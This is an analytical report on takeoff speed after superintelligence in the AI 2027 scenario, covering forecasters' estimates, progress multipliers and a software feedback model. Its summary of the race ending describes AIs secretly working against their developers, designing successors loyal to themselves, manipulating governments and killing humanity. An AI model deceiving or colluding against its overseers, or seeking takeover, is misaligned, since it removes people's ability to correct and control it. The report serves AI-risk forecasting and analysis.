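# Could progress after superintelligence be faster than the AI 2027 scenario projects?

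## What AI 2027 says happens before and after superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a fictional history of the years 2025 to 2035, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and become superintelligent at the end of 2027. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Superintelligent AIs then direct the building of factories and robots, the robots build more factories, and by 2030 machines run nearly everything. Some readers, and some of the scenario's own authors, think progress after superintelligence would be faster than the story describes, while others find even the published pace too fast. The scenario's authors worked out some parts in far more detail than others, which matters when judging between these views.

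### Who wrote it and how to read its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led AI 2027. Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Thomas Larsen, who had founded a group that advises American politicians on AI, worked on it full time with him. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team started from the present and wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

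Lifland told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, that the team wrote what they thought was most likely on large matters, such as timing and the role of governments, but had to fill in many details that were each improbable. He also said that always choosing the most likely event makes a story calmer than a real future would be. If every month has a 3% chance of something very strange, an author who writes this way will leave out all the strange events. Lifland thinks the team probably did too little to correct for this, which is a mild reason to suspect that the later chapters are too calm.

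The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later because the possible dates stretched much further after 2027 than before it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median at publication as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, both for AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project, suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than roughly four in five futures. By January 2026 the two medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, and the group has kept revising them. The AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would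 have come in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments had not acted to delay it.

A later start need not mean slower progress afterward, since every step could happen later without taking longer. But Lifland thinks that if AI automates coding early, that suggests each increase in ability takes relatively little computing power and few new ideas, so the remaining steps should also go quickly. By the same reasoning, a late start would suggest somewhat slower progress afterward.

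### Four milestones in nine months

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its numbered series of models. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. Agent-3 automates coding in March 2027, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. By September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-5 arrives in November.

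*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, marks this climb with four milestones. It assigns each a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Forecast median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
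| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All the cognitive work of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
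| Superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

More exactly, "faster" and "many copies" mean that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty agents for every human researcher it employs, each finishing tasks thirty times faster than the company's best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the skill gap between the company's median and best researchers in doublings, and place the superintelligent researcher twice that many doublings above the best. By the same measure, in every profession, a superintelligence leads the best human by twice as much as that person leads the median professional. That is far above any human, but it is only a minimum, so an AI that has just reached it in December 2027 may be much weaker than its successors.

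The forecast dates each step by estimating how long human researchers would need to complete it without AI help, on the same chips, and then shortening that time by the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guess is that humans would need 95 years for the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence. With AI doing the research, the step takes about two months.

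Their 80% interval for those 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, which is the source of the "after 2100" in the table. Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, they leave a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century. They suspect that this tail is too long. It is long partly because they hold the supply of chips fixed, so if software stops improving, nothing else in the model can advance AI. The early end of the interval is only six months before the scenario's date.

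The scenario runs four months ahead of the forecast's median. The authors had fixed the story's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast, and Lifland told Filan that moving the takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, would have required a lot of rewriting. They call the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. That is fair given how wide the interval is, and a four-month gap matters little here.

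### What the progress multiplier measures

A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research with AI achieves what five weeks would achieve without it. The figure covers the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments to run. This is partly why AI coders that finish tasks thirty times faster than the best human engineer speed up research only fivefold. The multiplier covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data on a fixed stock of chips. In the scenario's June 2027, the multiplier is 10, but overall AI progress is only about five times faster than normal, because about half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which has not sped up.

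The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. Suppose, in an example from the AI Futures Project, that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, has been halving every year under human research, and AI then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten more years, the AIs hit them after 18 to 37 days. The cost halves perhaps five to ten times in all and then levels off, even though the multiplier is still 100.

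For the same reason, a multiplier at one date is a poor guide to absolute progress at another. Lifland gave Filan the extreme example of an AI with a multiplier of a million working when algorithms are already almost as efficient as they can be. It would achieve very little then, even though it would transform the field if it were sent back to the present. The team's original model of the years before automated coding treated a doubled multiplier as doubled progress and ignored how much easy work was left, so it projected progress that was too fast.

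### The race ending

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a joint committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government over the following weeks.

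*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-5 as "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028, half a year after superintelligence. By then, a century has passed inside the collective of its copies. According to the footnotes, the copies think at 200 times human speed on average, so half a year is equivalent to 100 years for them.

The physical build-up begins in the same year. The US and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, open networks of special economic zones, where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. Displaced workers build the factories, with detailed instructions from Agent-5 through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the output is weapons and consumer goods, but most of it is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. On their own they would double in size about once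 a year, but they double faster because they can buy from the human economy. According to a footnote, this help matters most at the start, while there is still plenty of human equipment to cannibalise.

In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the AIs it replaces. Robots and factories crowd the zones by late 2029, so governments open new ones around the world. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled all of them and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around the remaining human areas for about three months and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space and formed it into rings of satellites around the sun.

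In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from a model whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with the goals its makers intended. Robot factories are running by May, and the US and China agree on a treaty in July. Humanity survives and begins settling the solar system around 2030, with a small group of people in control of the AIs.

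In AI 2027, Agent-5 waits until 2030 to take over because it chooses reliability over speed. It would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe by delaying a few years, but could lose everything in a failed coup. Lifland told Filan that the AIs are "not in a rush" and want to be sure that they can survive without people before they move. The timing of the takeover therefore doesn't show how fast a superintelligence could act, and someone who thinks it comes too late may disagree with the scenario about the AI's caution rather than about technology.

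The growth of the robot economy is a better guide to what AI 2027 treats as physically possible. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, by a rough estimate that compares Tesla's Shanghai plant with the Empire State Building. From this, AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might copy itself in under a year. The comparison is loose, since a car factory does not make car factories. But AI 2027 is more concerned that a year could be "a dramatic underestimate" of the speed, because plants and insects can double in weeks. Its extreme example is an artificial alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months.

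AI 2027 uses the cautious end of this range. Economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, so the economy doubles every seven or eight months. The algae would grow about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy.

Other physical figures in the scenario are judgements of the same kind. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent managers convert factories about five times faster than the combatants did in the Second World War. It cites a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. It heavily discounts this remark, and says it would otherwise project much faster growth. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence comes four months later than in the race ending, yet planners expect to reach a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, half a year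 sooner. The dates of the industrial build-up evidently do not come from a model, whereas the milestone dates partly do.

### A million-fold multiplier and human-scale robots

Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the progress multiplier will keep rising after superintelligence, from 2,000 to 1,000,000 by 2035. At a million, AI would do a year of human research on algorithms in about 32 seconds. In the main story, meanwhile, robots build factories in fenced zones at a pace somewhat faster than one doubling a year. In the slowdown ending, one of OpenBrain's models, not yet fully superintelligent, estimates that it could advance civilisation by decades within a year or two and "by aeons in the decade after that". In the same ending, the world of 2029 has fusion power, quantum computers and flying cars. Readers who find the ending too slow are mostly reacting to the mismatch between the speed of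 research and these physical results. They argue that a century of thought by minds better than any human's should produce something faster than an improved car factory.

The multiplier alone does not support that argument. It applies to research on AI software, where an experiment is a computation and a new idea can go into use almost as soon as it works. A new alloy or drug needs physical tests, and a new factory needs equipment that someone has to make and deliver. AI 2027 includes these delays: new medicines appear weekly in 2028 but still move slowly through the American drug regulator, and in the slowdown ending, robot design advances quickly while purchasing, assembly and transport delay production. The team did not estimate a multiplier for chemistry or construction. The figure of a million also partly reflects how different cases are averaged. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that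 AIs will eventually make discoveries that unaided humans never would, which makes the multiplier infinite in those areas, and they suggest reading the million as a sort of average over such cases and more ordinary ones.

Little effort went into the estimate of where the multiplier levels off. AI 2027 says the story would go basically the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000, which is less than the figure in its own table for the arrival of superintelligence.

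Still, there is a real argument for faster progress, with two parts that people often confuse. The first is that superintelligence is defined by cognitive ability, so it should speed up design and planning in every field, even if by much less than a million times. How much that speeds up physical work depends on how much of the delay comes from thinking and how much from waiting for physical processes. The second part is the speed at which AI itself keeps improving, which is oddly slow in the scenario after superintelligence. The multiplier rises 400-fold in the nine months from March to December 2027, from 5 to 2,000, then takes about seven years to rise another 500-fold. Each doubling takes about one month before superintelligence and nine or ten months after it. Diminishing returns could explain a slowdown of that size, but AI 2027 does not derive it.

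This report distinguishes two intervals. One runs from the first superintelligence, an AI that only just meets the definition in the table, to AI far stronger than that. In the race ending it lasts about six months, from December 2027 to the "wildly superintelligent" Agent-5 of mid-2028, though AI 2027 gives no measurable end point. The other runs from the first superintelligence to a transformed physical world, meaning one where automated industry has outgrown the human economy and no longer needs human labour. The scenario reaches that point around the start of 2030, a little over two years after the first superintelligence.

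Evidence about one interval may be irrelevant to the other. Software could improve a thousandfold in a week while the robot economy kept doubling once a year, because mines and assembly lines limited its growth. AI might also stop improving soon after it passed the best humans but still, after a few years of steady work, design machines that copy themselves in weeks.

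## Expert judgement: forecasters who think the ending is too slow

Several of the people who wrote AI 2027 think its ending is too slow. In 2026, one of them, Thomas Larsen, listed his largest disagreements with the scenario. He thinks the early chapters move too fast. He gives about a 12% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the scenario's date, and his median is in the early 2030s. But once AI is superhuman, he expects events to move faster than the scenario shows.

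Once AIs are better than the best humans at everything, Larsen expects them to become wildly superhuman within a few months. He thinks they would then be "somewhat more transformative more quickly" than in AI 2027. One of his examples is a swarm of tiny self-replicating robots that consumes the biosphere, doubling as fast as living things do, which he puts at between hours (amoebas) and months (rabbits). Another is an AI so persuasive that it effectively controls governments. He also expects large changes that nobody has thought of yet.

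### From expert level to superintelligence

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed about the ending and felt "a bit bad" about it. Lifland replied with numbers from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the simulation that replaced the takeoff forecast behind the scenario. The new model includes growth in computing power, which the old one held fixed. One of its milestones is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Larsen's few months begin roughly at this milestone.

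With Lifland's median settings, the model takes 1.5 years to get from TED-AI to superintelligence. He shortened this to between 1 and 1.25 years because the model leaves out what AI would do for chip design, chip production and the wider economy. If TED-AI came as early as 2027, his median would fall to between six months and a year, because early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in the model. The modelled chance of getting from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, to superintelligence within a year is 27% overall, but a bit over 40% if the automated coder arrives in 2027. The early case has since become more relevant, because in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

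Lifland said that he and Larsen differed by a factor of two to four, and that Larsen's view was not at the edge of his own range. Lifland gives about a 15% chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence takes three months or less. The chance of going from TED-AI to superintelligence in that time must be higher, since TED-AI is a later starting point.

None of these figures covers the period after superintelligence, because the model's last milestone is an AI first meeting the definition. Up to that point, the scenario moves at about Larsen's pace and faster than Lifland's, going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in four months. The two may also have different end points in mind. Lifland thought that an AI that just met the definition of superintelligence would "probably" count as wildly superhuman, but he put a question mark after "probably". If Larsen means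 something much stronger, they disagree by more than a factor of four.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model, reports a 43% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within three years, which Lifland raised to 60% in his personal forecast. He did so partly, again, because of the automation of chip-making and the economy, and partly because he thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs less computing power for experiments. He raised the chance of doing it within one year only from 26% to 30%. In August 2026 Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, told Filan that his median for the same step was two years, with a one-in-five chance of it taking about ten years or more.

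Kokotajlo also moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model's takeoff predictions less than its dates, and he isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He is partly inclined to think that a later arrival would bring a faster takeoff. If AI automates research late, companies will have accumulated a lot of computing power, and the first methods to work will probably use it inefficiently, so improvement from there could be extremely fast. This argument weakens the suggestion that a late start would mean slower progress afterward.

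Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that chess and Go programs went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. He takes this as a sign that the distance from expert to best in the world is short, and he thinks self-improvement could shorten the time further. However, human training data helps an AI more in reaching human level than in going beyond it. An AI can also beat experts in a contest because it is far ahead in some skills, while still being weak in others. The games are better evidence for a gap of a few years than for one of a few months. But those programs did not do the research that improved them, so the comparison leaves out the main reason to expect a shorter gap this time.

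One participant in Larsen's thread doubted that early automation would bring superintelligence much closer. In this participant's view, AIs that can do only routine research would use up the easy improvements that existing chips allow in months instead of years. They would then have to wait for many more chips, or for new ideas, which they would find no faster than humans do.

### Human-scale robots and the charge of respectability

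Lifland "tentatively" agreed with Larsen that the physical world would change faster than in the story, though he said he had no "great framework or world model" behind his predictions. He also agreed that the team should have mentioned nanotechnology, but pointed out that Larsen's range of doubling times, from hours to months, is enormous. A stock of machines that doubles every twelve hours grows a millionfold in ten days. If it doubles every two months, the same growth takes more than three years. Lifland thinks doubling times of months would lead to progress about as fast as in AI 2027, or perhaps slower, so most of Larsen's disagreement with the scenario depends on the fast end of his range.

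In 2026, a critic on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, objected more sharply, calling the ending "optimized for respectability over accuracy". The critic was objecting to the special economic zones and the robot economy, where human-sized robots build factories that make more human-sized robots. The critic expects competition to favour the smallest machine that can usefully copy itself, and thinks that anyone who leaves out biology and nanotechnology is unknowingly making the strong claim that millions of superintelligences, thinking tens or hundreds of times faster than people, would get nowhere in those fields for years or decades.

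This is a good reply to someone who thinks such machines are impossible, or who dismisses them as too hard to build without saying why. It is weaker against someone who thinks they are possible but slow to develop, because a series of laboratory tests can take years even if the scientists planning them think very fast. The critic expects massively parallel experiments and better simulations to remove most of that delay, but that claim needs its own evidence.

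Other readers objected that the AI 2027 team had considered faster growth. The fast-breeding insects and the artificial alga are both in the scenario's expandable notes. In their takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore. The critic accepted the correction and limited the criticism to the main narrative. Larsen agreed with the post's main point in a comment. He said he had argued for a much wilder ending while the team was writing, and still thought it was a mistake to give superhuman persuasion and nanotechnology such a small role.

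Larsen's comment shows that the team disagreed about the ending, but not that the others wanted to look respectable. Lifland came closer to confirming that motive when he told Filan that more very strange events would have given critics ammunition, though he was speaking of the scenario in general. One commenter thought respectability was a good reason, because a story full of nanotechnology would lose every reader who believes nanotechnology is impossible. Whatever the motive, the main narrative is a poor guide to how fast the team thinks machines could multiply.

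One AI 2027 author, probably Kokotajlo, gave a much faster estimate in another discussion. He expected to wait "a year or two" for a robot economy comparable to grass, which presumably means one that copies itself in weeks. He thought the person he was replying to expected doubling times of around a year for decades. He stressed that he was very uncertain.

The same author denied that AI progress slows down in the scenario after 2028. He had imagined AIs doing research at unprecedented speed and becoming steadily more intelligent, apart from pauses for expensive experiments. In his view, readers would not notice because a lack of intelligence would no longer be limiting anything by then. This fits badly with the scenario's own figures for the progress multiplier, which rises much more slowly after superintelligence. But it implies that his forecast of a grass-like economy could hold even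 if AI stopped improving quickly once it became superintelligent, provided that the first superintelligences could already design the machines for that economy and that building them took a year or two.

When Filan asked why the takeover in AI 2027 comes more than two years after superintelligence, Lifland said the authors did not feel strongly about the number and had not thought much about the exact timing. Filan suggested that, since AI was improving so quickly, something else must be limiting the pace, perhaps the time needed to build physical things. Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic and added that robot doubling times are hard to predict.

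### Persuasion and political delay

Machines that multiply quickly need land and permission. In AI 2027, governments grant both by creating special economic zones in stages. Larsen thinks a superintelligence could shorten this process. In the scenario, the AI gains enough political power to stop people from interfering with the growth of AI and industry, though Larsen points out that people were more or less on course not to interfere anyway. His best guess is that an AI with superhuman political skill could in practice do what it liked, and so would consolidate its power sooner, without spending several years pretending that humans were in charge.

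Lifland partly agrees. He expects a superintelligence to be at least somewhat better than the best politicians in history, and probably much better, but he calls being able to do whatever it wants "a very high bar". He thinks that an AI with a few months, rather than many years, might be able to persuade people only of things they would not have strongly opposed without its influence. He considers it more likely than Larsen does that an AI would have the amount of influence shown in AI 2027, or somewhat more.

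In the race ending, though, an AI limited in this way could still get most of what it needs, because the arms race already makes leaders willing to waive the usual rules. Extraordinary persuasion would save more time if governments resisted. It might not bring the takeover forward much either. Lifland told Filan that by the end of 2027 humans have already lost the ability to stop the AI. After that, the pretence of human control does little to hinder it.

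Persuasion can also speed up a mine or an assembly line only by getting more people to work on it. The argument is strongest for delays caused by permits, treaties and public opposition. Nobody has estimated how much of the scenario's two years these delays account for, and neither Larsen nor Lifland cites any experiment on how persuasive AI is.

### Critics who find the scenario too fast

The best-known technical critic of AI 2027, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, criticised the model used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version of the model extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in its faster variant each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four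 years whether AI starts with tasks of fifteen minutes or of a nanosecond. titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve over others that fit the past equally well and imply far slower growth.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The main correction would have moved the median date of the superhuman coder about nine months later, but the team denied that the model was "bad". This exchange doesn't bear directly on the years after superintelligence, but forecasts of those years can have the same problem. Anyone who assumes that each doubling of AI ability takes a fixed fraction less time than the last has already assumed an explosion by a particular date.

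Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, only partly shares this criticism. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he expects slightly slower progress up to superintelligence than AI 2027 projects, because companies will hit more bottlenecks and have more trouble widening them. He also thinks that a story built from the most plausible next step is too smooth because it leaves out strange events. Those events may on balance be delays, since a hardware breakthrough can speed progress up, but a war or strict regulation can slow it down by more.

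Harms largely agrees with Larsen, however, about what happens after superintelligence. He expects AIs to use superhuman persuasion to win over as many people as possible, especially leaders, and he wonders whether they would need special zones if they could persuade people to let them build everywhere. He expects crude nanotechnology sooner than the scenario does. He also doubts that most robots would be humanoid, since billions of human-shaped workers already exist and other bodies would be more efficient.

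### How independent the opinions are

The estimates cover different intervals, so they are not directly comparable. The scenario's own figures are in the first two rows.

| Source | From | To | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | First superintelligence | "Wildly superintelligent" AI | About 6 months |
| AI 2027, race ending | First superintelligence | Robot economy that no longer needs people | A little over 2 years |
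| Larsen | AI better than the best humans at everything | Wildly superhuman AI | A few months |
| Lifland's settings in the AI Futures Model | TED-AI | Superintelligence | 1.5 years |
| Lifland, allowing for hardware and industry | TED-AI | Superintelligence | 1 to 1.25 years |
| Lifland, if TED-AI comes in 2027 | TED-AI | Superintelligence | 6 months to 1 year |
| Lifland, overall | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median 2 years; about 15% on 3 months or less |
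| Probably Kokotajlo | Not stated, presumably superintelligence | Robot economy comparable to grass | 1 to 2 years |
| Harms | Superintelligence | Crude nanotechnology | Sooner than in AI 2027; no figure |

Larsen, Lifland and Kokotajlo all think the ending should have been faster or stranger. Their view has some value as evidence because they are criticising their own published work and know how little thought went into some of its dates. They also have good forecasting records. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for 2022 to 2026 held up well. But those forecasts covered a few years in which the world still resembled the past, and nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligence does.

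Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be, because they worked on the same scenario full time and argued over the same drafts. The model behind Lifland's figures does not add much independent support, since its developers say that only some of its settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo thinks that, for takeoff, disputes about how to build the model currently matter more than better measurements of its settings.

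Forecasters outside the team can also change their views together for similar reasons. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that many people revised their forecasts after one report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's change of mind is notable because he had earlier written a well-known case for slow takeoff, but he was responding to the same report that moved the AI Futures Project. His new forecast is also about how soon AI becomes dangerous, not how fast the world changes after superintelligence.

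A wider poll would not settle the question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every human occupation, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Answers that shift by 69 years with the wording of the question are no guide to whether a robot economy doubles in weeks or in months. Informed people also disagree about much more basic points. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought the AI 2027 team together with two prominent critics. The team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the critics expect it to spread much as earlier technologies did.

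The insiders' views are good evidence that AI 2027's robot economy is not the fastest outcome its authors take seriously. But they do little to show that the faster outcomes are likely, and together they should count for little more than one well-informed opinion. Lifland says he has no framework for the physical changes and Larsen thinks the details are impossible to predict, so direct evidence about factories, organisms and laboratories should carry more weight than any of their figures.

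## Theory: how AI research done by AI could keep accelerating

The forecasters lack a framework for the physical changes after superintelligence, but there is a simple theory of how fast AI keeps improving AI. Better AI does more research, the research finds better algorithms, and those algorithms make better AI on the same chips. Much of the theory comes from Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) splits this software feedback loop into stages. A higher score on a general index of AI ability means more research labour, which increases total research effort, which leads to a higher score. Each improvement in effect adds researchers, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. A single number, r, determines which effect is stronger.

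### The feedback model

Call all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far E, and the effectiveness of that software S. The unit of E can be a year of work by an AI company's human research staff. S is the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling S is as good as doubling the number of AI researchers. The model assumes that

S = E^r

where r is the returns to software research. Each doubling of E brings r doublings of S. If r is 2, twice the effort makes software four times as effective. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to make software twice as effective.

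While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows at a rate proportional to S. Doubling S requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But AI that is twice as effective supplies that effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

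If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Infinitely many doublings |
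|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 164 months | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.5 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

The last column gives the total time for an endless series of doublings, as in titotal's criticism. It is the length of the first doubling divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. For r = 1.2 this is 1 / (1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 months, and for r = 4 it is about 2.5 months. The series has no finite sum when r is 1 or less.

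No real process could reach the end of the series. With r = 4, the sixth doubling would take about two days, whereas training a new AI system can take months. Experiments always take some time, and even the best algorithms can get only so much out of a given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, r must fall. A finite sum therefore means that AI would soon run into some limit, but the formula does not specify what it is. The table also shows that a small increase in r, from 0.8 to 1.2, cuts the time for a millionfold improvement from almost fourteen years to eight months.

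### AI 2027's calculation

Kokotajlo and Lifland used a version of this model to forecast the middle step of takeoff, from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR). They started from an earlier point, when AI can do the work of an AI company's median researcher. They guessed that software research by then would total about ten years at 2025 staffing, and that humans alone would need five more years to reach the SAR. Total effort would therefore grow from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5.

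By definition, the SIAR is twice as many doublings of skill above the SAR as the SAR is above the median researcher, so the model requires twice as many doublings of effort. Effort must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years to 33.75. The difference is 18.75, or about 19 years of human research.

AI then does those 19 years of work much faster. With a SAR's progress multiplier of 25 throughout, they would take nine months, and with a SIAR's 250 they would take four weeks. If the multiplier rises smoothly from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, by the same percentage for each year of work done, the time is

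(18.75 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.29 years

or about three and a half months, which matches the 0.3 years from their simulation. The same arithmetic, with the multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, shrinks the 95 human years of the last step to two months.

The result is very sensitive to the guess that humans would need five years for the first step. If they needed ten, they would need 60 for the second. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the first step, 1 to 25 years, becomes 2.3 to 380 years for the second. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch estimated that humans would need only 11.5 years for the second step, but that it would still take a full year with AI. They evidently expected AI to speed up research much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

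### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's multiplier by multiplying guesses about several benefits. Fast coding would let a company concentrate its chips on the most urgent project (a factor of 1.5 to 3), run smaller experiments and waste fewer of them (1.2 to 2 each), and design more informative ones (1.1 to 1.5). They lowered the estimate slightly because identical copies share blind spots. The product was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

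The same method gave 417 for the SAR. This seemed too high to them, so they used two other methods instead, which gave 26 and 24.

For the estimate of 26, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined that every researcher at the company worked thirty times faster, leaving each with a thirtieth of the computing power for every hour of thought. They had asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. (Their formula actually gives 26%, so they made a small error.) Thirty times 22% is roughly 7. They multiplied this by 3, a figure they brainstormed, for having thirty times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then roughly halved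 the total to account for a lack of diversity, an adjustment they call a wild guess.

The factor of 2.5 came from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median one. Their median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is already halfway between the two cases, so they took the square root, which is 2.5.

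Kokotajlo and Lifland based the estimate of 24 on an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading companies estimated how fast progress would be with thirty copies of each colleague, all working thirty times faster. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to count software progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5.

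They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both methods depend on the same eight people. The next multiplier also depends on those eight, who estimated how much of the difference came from research taste (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Their median was 3.25. The SIAR is two such steps above the SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the SIAR's multiplier is about 10 times the SAR's, or 250. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied by another 8, reduced from about 18 to allow for diminishing returns.

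The six answers about computing power mattered just as much, and ranged from no slowdown to a fivefold one. Using the unadjusted median of 60% would raise the first factor from 7 to 14, and a fivefold slowdown would lower it to less than 3. All this makes a large multiplier for fully automated research plausible, but the figure of 2,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Estimates of r

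Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated r from their other guesses rather than measuring it. If effort grows by half and research then becomes about five times faster, r is log 5 / log 1.5, or about 4. If the same gain takes ten years of human work instead of five, r is 2.3.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used historical data to compare how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. If software doubles in effectiveness every ten months while cumulative effort doubles every twelve, for example, r is 1.2. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's best guess for r fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by early 2025. He then gave even odds that full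 automation would compress three years of normal AI progress into one, a large jump but much smaller than the one in AI 2027.

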